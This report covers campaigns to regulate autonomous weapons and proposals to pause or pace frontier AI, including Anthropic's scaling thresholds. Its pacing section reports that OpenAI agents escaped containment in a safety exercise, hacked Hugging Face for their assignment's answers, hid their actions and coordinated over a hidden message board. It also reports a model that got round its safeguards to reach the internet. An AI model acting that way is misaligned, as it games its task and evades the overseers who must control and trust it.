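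The campaign relied heavily on the principle of distinction instead, and argued that machines could not tell civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer point out that better technology could make this argument obsolete. Suppose pilots hit civilians by mistake in four of every 100 drone attacks, and the Gannet does so in two. Anyone who opposed the Gannet only because it was inaccurate would now have a reason to prefer it. An army that no longer needed a pilot for each drone might still make 1,000 attacks instead of 100, and so hit civilians 20 times instead of four. That would be a reason to regulate the number of attacks, but not to ban the weapon.

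Rosert and Sauer also thought the phrase "killer robots" attracted journalists but made the weapons sound like science fiction and helped opponents call the talks premature. Governments had dismissed blinding lasers in much the same way in the 1970s and 1980s. Yet some autonomous weapons already existed, including the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radars and attacks them without human intervention.

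Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign was not ready to leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for another forum. Only 30 states supported a ban in 2020, and no government had taken the lead as Canada had with mines and Norway with cluster munitions. Research on how new norms spread suggests that they need the support of about a third of all states, including some influential ones, before others follow.

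They acknowledge that their method cannot show which part of a strategy matters most. Both earlier campaigns succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether failed campaigns used the same methods. A bigger problem is that they concentrate on strategy and say little about what armies would lose under a ban. Blinding lasers added little to what armies could already do, whereas autonomy lets a drone finish its attack after an enemy has jammed its radio link. Governments might have refused to give that up no matter how well the campaign argued.

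### Rosert and Sauer's advice and the campaign's case against it

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners rely mainly on human dignity. The argument is that a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, even if it never makes a mistake. They advised against demanding a ban and suggested a treaty requiring human control instead. They also wanted campaigners to challenge the CCW's consensus rule, since the convention does not strictly require consensus and parties could in theory vote.

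The campaign had already begun to ask for a duty of control, as Rosert and Sauer noted, but it has not given up bans. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) insists that a treaty must prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It also warns that the talks have concentrated so much on compliance with existing law that governments may neglect the wider importance of human control. There is good reason to want both kinds of rule, because an army can always claim that its procedures provide enough control but would find it harder to justify a Gannet loaded with images of people.

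The advice on dignity also conflicts with the advice to stay in the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *The Way Forward* (2022) complains that some states insisted on discussing only the law of war in the CCW, although UN human rights experts had raised wider questions of ethics and human rights. It argues that negotiations on a new treaty could cover all three. If campaigners had followed Rosert and Sauer's advice in full, they would have made their best argument in the forum where opponents could most easily exclude it.

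Voting in the CCW would also be difficult to introduce. States that benefit from the veto would probably object to losing it, and most other parties have been unwilling to force a decision.

### How many governments want a treaty

Support has grown a great deal since 2020, though the total depends on what countries are asked to support. In August 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries, including some outside the CCW, in favour of some kind of binding instrument. Fewer have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW's draft text. There were 42 in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), and more than 70 by August 2026. Of those 70 or more, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership.

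The new supporters include states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots noted in November 2025. In a joint paper, France, Germany and other states called the draft "a sufficient basis" for the expert group's work (United Nations, 2025). Neither France nor Germany seems likely to sign a ban on everything in the first four rows of the Gannet table, so the two-tier approach probably helped bring them in. The war in Ukraine must have helped too, because it made autonomous weapons seem much less far-fetched.

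### The expert report of September 2026

The expert group had failed to reach agreement before. In 2021 delegations, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of a draft report, so the chair had to issue it as a personal summary, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group three years to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

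The new chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and kept revising it as delegations commented. On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted the final version by consensus. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting for the November conference (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, automatic transcript).

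The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, which the group had been unable to do since 2017. It also affirms that the law of war applies and that armies need control and human judgement to comply with it. Other parts cover how to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, understand its likely effects, and hold people accountable.

On the group's last day, American and Russian diplomats forced it to drop several safeguards from the text it had been working on, including a rule that people must review targets chosen by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also covered the investigation. Its article, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), adds that the deletions included references to ethics and a requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably. The changes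 were made in a closed session, without campaigners or UN cameras. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

At the preparatory meeting, Brazil complained that the report no longer acknowledged the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. That language would have covered version B of the Gannet. France and Spain said that the report kept the two tiers of prohibitions and regulations, while Cuba said that the division had gone. It seems to have survived, but with very little left in the tier of prohibitions.

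American policy at home may explain some of the deletions. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to those the diplomats removed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September it had not published a new version. If the American delegation had accepted the old wording in Geneva, it would have endorsed rules its own government was rewriting.

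### What the opponents objected to

Russia and the United States both resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but for different reasons. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. It argues that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepts that people should control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how.

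The United States praised the report's passages on human judgement and asked for the work to continue for several more years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups. It also wanted states to share their practices voluntarily. At the November conference, it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to JURIST.

Other governments had narrower worries. India did not want a treaty to stigmatise new technology or hold back civilian research. Singapore said many people saw a binding treaty as the "gold standard", but thought one would hardly be effective without the states that develop and operate the weapons. China said it supported new rules and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Israel opposed a timetable for a binding instrument, and Britain did not join an October appeal for negotiations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules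 on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

More precise drafting might satisfy India, and Singapore could drop its objection if the main military powers joined. But if Russia means what it says, no division into tiers will satisfy it, because it objects to any new restriction.

### The November conference

In the October appeal, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push at the conference and also wanted a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A clear majority backed a slower version with a 2028 deadline.

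In an advocacy group's newsletter, Løvold describes how the majority's text was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on Monday, the first day. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol". Another passage now said that the document would mainly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

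On Friday, supporters of a treaty made a series of concessions to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement. They first accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would become a protocol, and then dropped that presumption. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday morning with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

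The parties had used the same verb in December 2021, when they told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). In five years the group's task had gone from measures to elements of an instrument, and then to an instrument. That is some progress, but the parties still have to agree by consensus on whether the result will be binding.

### How officials and campaigners read the result

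Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also said that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, told reporters that the coming talks should work out which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate, as quoted in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

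Campaigners were much less impressed. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said it did not provide the urgent action needed. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, the group that published Løvold's account, complained that states had put the problem off for two more years. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

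The campaigners have the better evidence. By Friday night the majority had already dropped its demand for a binding treaty, but Russia still rejected the word "negotiate". Russia will have the same veto in 2028, and the mandate gives it no new reason to agree. Officials can fairly reply that they might otherwise have left that night with no mandate at all.

### Whether the two-tier demand was a retreat

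The ICRC's proposal concedes rather little. It would ban Gannets that hunt people or behave unpredictably, and forbid sending any Gannet over towns for hours. Its main concession is to allow version D, which attacks a few tanks in an empty desert under supervision, and it's doubtful whether the 2013 demand covered that version. Designers can also tell fairly clearly from the proposal what to avoid, so it is better described as a more exact ban with rules attached.

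The campaign did lose ground later, during the drafting. It said in August 2026 that the experts' text did not deal with weapons that target people, so the proposed ban on those weapons had been dropped before the last round of cuts. Those cuts then removed the requirement of predictability, and with it the clearest grounds for banning unpredictable weapons. The remaining text is mostly regulation, and it is not legally binding.

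Campaigners still publicly demand a ban. The website that carries Stop Killer Robots' *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* describes the group's policy as new law "to ensure human control over force", but its petition is for "a treaty banning killer robots".

The two-tier approach won over governments in the middle more than opponents. Russia and the United States accepted a description of autonomous weapons and the principle that armies need human judgement and control. But the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its own rules since 2012, and Russia reads the principle as leaving the details to each state. Neither gave up a weapon or a way of using one. A simple ban would probably have done no better with them, since they object to both binding prohibitions and binding rules.

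### Ways around the veto

Supporters of a treaty have a little-used option inside the CCW. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it. A majority is 65 parties, and by August 2026, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate. Panama raised this option at the September meeting. The conference would be open to all states, but Article 8 requires it to adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations, but Russia might still be able to block the adoption of a protocol.

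The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Six of the seven states that led the push in Geneva sponsored the following year's draft resolution, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The Assembly could also order treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Delegates there could discuss ethics, human rights and the use of autonomous weapons by police, which the CCW does not cover.

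A group of governments could instead negotiate on its own, as others did for landmines in the Ottawa process. Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Stop Killer Robots had said in August that the forum mattered less than getting started.

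Some of the conditions that Rosert and Sauer found missing in 2020 now exist. The 98 states that campaigners counted at the November conference are about half of the world's countries, and seven governments have taken the lead together. But many supporters of a treaty want it negotiated in the CCW. In September South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned against moving them elsewhere, and Germany called the CCW the right place for them. Brazil said the CCW offered the best path but added that the world could not wait indefinitely. Russia called any other forum counterproductive. Nobody yet knows how many of the 98 would join the seven states in negotiations outside the CCW.

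A treaty that the main military powers did not join would have to influence them through stigma, as the mine ban has done to some extent. That would be harder with autonomous weapons. Investigators can photograph a mine and often identify who made it. After a Gannet attack, they might find pieces of a drone, but they would seldom find evidence of whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

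## Frontier AI: from calls to pause to calls to slow down together

Campaigners against autonomous weapons first called for a ban and later added rules to their demands. Campaigners on frontier AI first called for a six-month pause, in 2023, and many now want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also began asking for a slowdown, which they call pacing, but they want to keep building while it lasts. No law yet requires any of these measures.

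### What each proposal would stop, and for how long

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from US senator Bernie Sanders's office. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. OpenAI had a particular reason to dislike the proposed pause, because its rivals could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4.

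PauseAI, a protest group founded the same year, proposed a treaty that would require an international agency's approval for large training runs. Work on the most powerful models would stay paused until developers could show that the models were safe and under democratic control.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It demanded a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026). Because this prohibition has conditions for ending, it is closer to a pause with no set end date.

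The most detailed American proposal, a bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, combines a ban with a pause.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period, which laboratories were to spend writing shared safety rules |
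| PauseAI's treaty | Training the most powerful general models | No date | Proof of safety, and democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | No date | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Permanently | Only a new law |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the pause | Developing advanced AI | No date | A working federal regulator with rules and a review process |

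The conditions for ending some of these pauses are much harder to meet than others. Officials could meet the Sanders–Casar bill's condition by hiring staff and writing rules, even if nobody had learned anything new about making AI safe. PauseAI and the 2025 signatories ask for scientific knowledge that may take decades to acquire. The 2025 statement also doesn't say who would decide whether a consensus existed. A government that wanted to resume could therefore appoint a sympathetic panel, and one that wanted to continue the pause could point to any dissenting scientist.

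### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban

Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and released it on 23 September. It would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. After the department wrote its rules and the pause ended, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the maximum penalty for some violations at 20 years in prison. The bill would also direct the United States to seek agreements to stop superintelligence worldwide, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office.

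The bill's definition of superintelligence may be broader than its title suggests. According to Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the definition covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

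Suppose a company sells a model that programs, translates, keeps accounts and reviews contracts as well as trained people do, but cannot manage a team or design an experiment. If four kinds of work count as a broad range, the company is already selling superintelligence, and the ban on it is permanent. If the range has to include nearly all mental work, the ban may cover no existing product, and only the temporary pause would have an immediate effect. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in July that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If Zhao is right, companies will soon have systems that might meet even the narrower definition. Sanders and Casar may have defined superintelligence too broadly, whereas the laser protocol's definition was so narrow that armies kept nearly all their lasers.

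Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed by the end of the current session in early January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the November elections to change the balance of power in Washington, so a new version may do better. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it.

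Other members of Congress want much less. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines on deploying AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Common Dreams points out that companies could ignore the guidelines.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that now has 1,386 signatures. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that no company slows down by itself because each company and country is under intense pressure from its competitors.

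The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown, and a government could agree to their request without ever using the tools. That helps to explain why such senior people signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

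Their personal comments show a wider range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought the statement was valuable partly because it let everyone know that others saw a possible need to coordinate. He wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

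News of an accident then made the question more urgent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide their actions and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed this only after the attack.

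### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he moved from preparing for a slowdown to asking for one. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) since about the summer. His second was that he feared a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

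Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made "little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do deceive and cheat, so he now expects that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about safety research that needs capable models, but it is less convincing about the rest of the 2023 letter, since governments could have used six months, or three years, to write laws and train inspectors whatever the models could do.

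He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei conceded that the company's own safety reports, however long, could not replace outsiders, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

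Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagreed, and Parekh recounts that Washington then called the idea a hoax. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and in February Amodei had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. A company that endorses a joint slowdown gives up little until someone else agrees to it.

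### Five principles and a 14-day wait

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Three of them concern oversight of the companies and their models. First, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Second, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Third, every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

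The fourth principle would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth, a company whose model crossed a set capability threshold could not train it further or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

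Amodei also described what Anthropic was already doing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic had also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

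| Measure | Who would have to follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Voluntary, already started |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment |
| Delay of at least six weeks in pretraining | Anthropic | Voluntary, for one generation of models |
| Hold on releasing new frontier models | Anthropic | Voluntary, until its misuse filters improve |
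| The five principles, including the 60-to-90-day wait | All frontier companies in the United States | Outline of a law |
| Joint limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries | Proposal |
| Agreement with China | Governments | Proposal |

Nothing in the table is legally binding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, recommended that the rest of the industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it too is voluntary. Anthropic could end any of its own measures with an announcement.

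The 14-day wait also depends on Anthropic's judgement, because the company decides whether a model "advances the frontier". It may also use the model for safety research from the first day. Safety and capability research overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better assistant for building the next one. Embedded evaluators could check how staff use a new model during the wait, which is a good reason to have introduced them first.

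Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay.

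### How much time the waits would gain

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days per model, because research continues with the older model during the wait. Suppose developing the next model takes 120 days with the older model's help and 60 days with the newer one's. If the company has to wait 14 days before using the newer model, its staff spend those days on work that would have taken seven days with the newer one. The next model is therefore ready after 67 days instead of 60. A 60-day wait would delay it by 30 days, and a 90-day wait by 45. These delays add up over several models.

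Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made more careful estimates with a model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the later automation of nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
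| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The median estimate is that the single six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, because a company that starts training six weeks late can lose customers to a rival, but its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the field as a whole hardly slows.

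Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges and are based on the assumption that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A real law would probably start later and cover less.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants a complete stop, found the 14-day wait almost too small to discuss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but he now puts the figure at 85. Even if there are six more generations of models before AI reaches a dangerous level, as he supposes, the waits would add up to 12 weeks at most.

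### China's progress as a limit on delay

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the United States slows down alone, it can delay by roughly that long before China catches up. By Lifland's estimates, the 60-to-90-day wait would use up most of a six-month lead, or less than half of a twelve-month one, by the time AI had automated office work. The United States might be able to delay longer, since Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down somewhat too.

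Amodei would protect the United States' lead by tightening export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But a lead of months is useful only if safety researchers can finish their work in that time.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly on this point. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, more than any American lead could provide, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

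Pausing first is risky because China could draw out the talks while it caught up. Lifland's plan allows for that, but it requires American officials to recognise the stalling in time and restart an industry that had stopped. Amodei's plan avoids the risk but relies on researchers solving in a year or two a problem that Lifland expects to take much longer. Most of their dispute about pausing depends on how long that problem will take to solve, and neither has strong evidence about it.

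Amodei credits the White House with moving in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards cooperation.

### Who would write the rules

Critics on the left and the right distrust a speed limit proposed by the leading AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A limit that slowed every company equally would also keep the leader ahead.

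Amodei's November outline answers part of this complaint. It would give the government the power to block models. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits just for following the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points. But Anthropic would still have a large influence on details such as which models count as "significantly" more capable.

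David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has the opposite worry, that regulation would burden smaller developers. He objects to the threshold in Anthropic's proposals, which is 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations used to train a model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) points out that the company's June framework would cover a developer only if it also had more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold but earned $40 million and spent $200 million would be exempt. The revenue and spending test largely answers Sacks's concern about small companies, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

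Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not think the delay would cost the company much, but the rise doesn't prove that they welcomed it, because technology shares were recovering generally and the company had just joined several stock indexes.

### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

American antitrust law generally bars competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could be such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He asked for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

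On 18 September, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

The subscribers' case will be difficult if it rests mainly on public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that customers must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Most of the executives had endorsed an idea without promising to do anything.

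A real agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule forbidding its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. AI companies that agreed among themselves on a 60-day wait could expect a similar ruling, even if the wait made everyone safer.

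In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts this question. In its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have some reason for caution, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to release products can easily end up discussing prices. But guidance would not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did. A law requiring every company to wait the same length of time would solve more of the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with its rivals.

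### Whether the campaign for a ban has become a campaign for pacing

The demand with the most powerful supporters has shifted from a pause to a joint slowdown, but few of the people who wanted a pause have lowered their demands. The Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and an open-ended prohibition in 2025. Sanders and Casar then announced a proposal for a permanent prohibition nine days before Amodei's first essay, and went ahead with it after the essay appeared. Support for a joint slowdown comes mostly from company leaders who never backed a ban and kept building AI throughout. In the campaign on autonomous weapons, by contrast, the campaigners themselves changed what they asked for.

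Some people belong to both groups. Musk signed the 2023 letter and welcomed Amodei's essay, although he runs a company that builds frontier models. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the Sanders–Casar bill. Lifland wants a pause, but he also supports Amodei's first three principles and calls the waiting period promising. He objects to the fifth principle because he thinks the science of judging model safety is too weak to guide decisions about which models to block. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.

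The legal proposals are also more alike than the slogans. Sanders and Casar's bill would let companies deploy advanced AI with federal approval once its pause ended. Amodei's outline would let the government stop a training run until safety caught up, which for that company would be a pause with no fixed end. But the bill would stop all advanced development until a regulator was ready, while the outline would let development continue unless the government stepped in. The goals also differ, since Amodei wants to reach very powerful AI safely and the bill would forbid anyone to build it.

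Pause advocates therefore have to decide whether to help pass a law they consider too weak. Häggström's response suggests he would see little point in it. Lifland would accept the waiting period as a first step and press for a longer one. He thinks even Anthropic's 14 days are useful practice.

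## Conditional scaling: how safety thresholds work, and how the promise to pause was dropped

Under the law Amodei outlined in November 2026, a company would have to stop training a model if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic once promised to do this without a law. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, it committed to pausing if it could not put the right safeguards in place in time. It withdrew the promise in February 2026.

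The policy was the first of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. These policies are the main form of conditional scaling, in which a developer keeps building more capable AI as long as stated safety measures are in place at each level of capability.

### From a dangerous capability to a pause

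The method has five steps:

1. Name a capability that could lead to a catastrophe, such as helping people make biological weapons.
2. Set a threshold, the level of that capability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. Test models for the capability at regular intervals.
4. Decide in advance which safeguards a model above the threshold needs.
5. Stop if those safeguards are missing, and resume when they are in place.

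Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after the containment levels of biology laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 applied to models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping amateurs with weapons. It required filters that were hard to bypass, and security good enough to keep criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

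A model can become dangerous between two tests, so the 2023 policy included a safety margin. Anthropic had to test at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method. It also had to design the tests to trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous.

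Suppose Anthropic is training a model called Heron, which will be able to help an amateur make a biological weapon once it reaches 60 units of effective compute. The alarm must therefore go off at 10 units. Testers find nothing worrying at 9 units, so the next test is due at 36, and this time the alarm goes off, still well short of 60. Anthropic's security would not yet stop a criminal gang from copying the weights, so the company has to pause training. It can resume once its security meets ASL-3 and it has written the tests for the level above. If the security had been ready and only the filters were weak, Anthropic could have continued training but would have had to delay the release.

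In practice, nobody knows in advance where the 60 is. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that in one area it had not designed its tests around the sixfold margin, because its methods could not predict capabilities that precisely. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Version 2.0, published that month, dropped the sixfold figure and allowed six months between tests. But it required staff to make the case that a model was well below a threshold, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue.

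This burden of proof mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic did not have to pause because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, so it applied them as a precaution and released the model.

Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights from sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. That may well be right, but Anthropic had relaxed a requirement just before having to meet it, without needing anyone else's permission.

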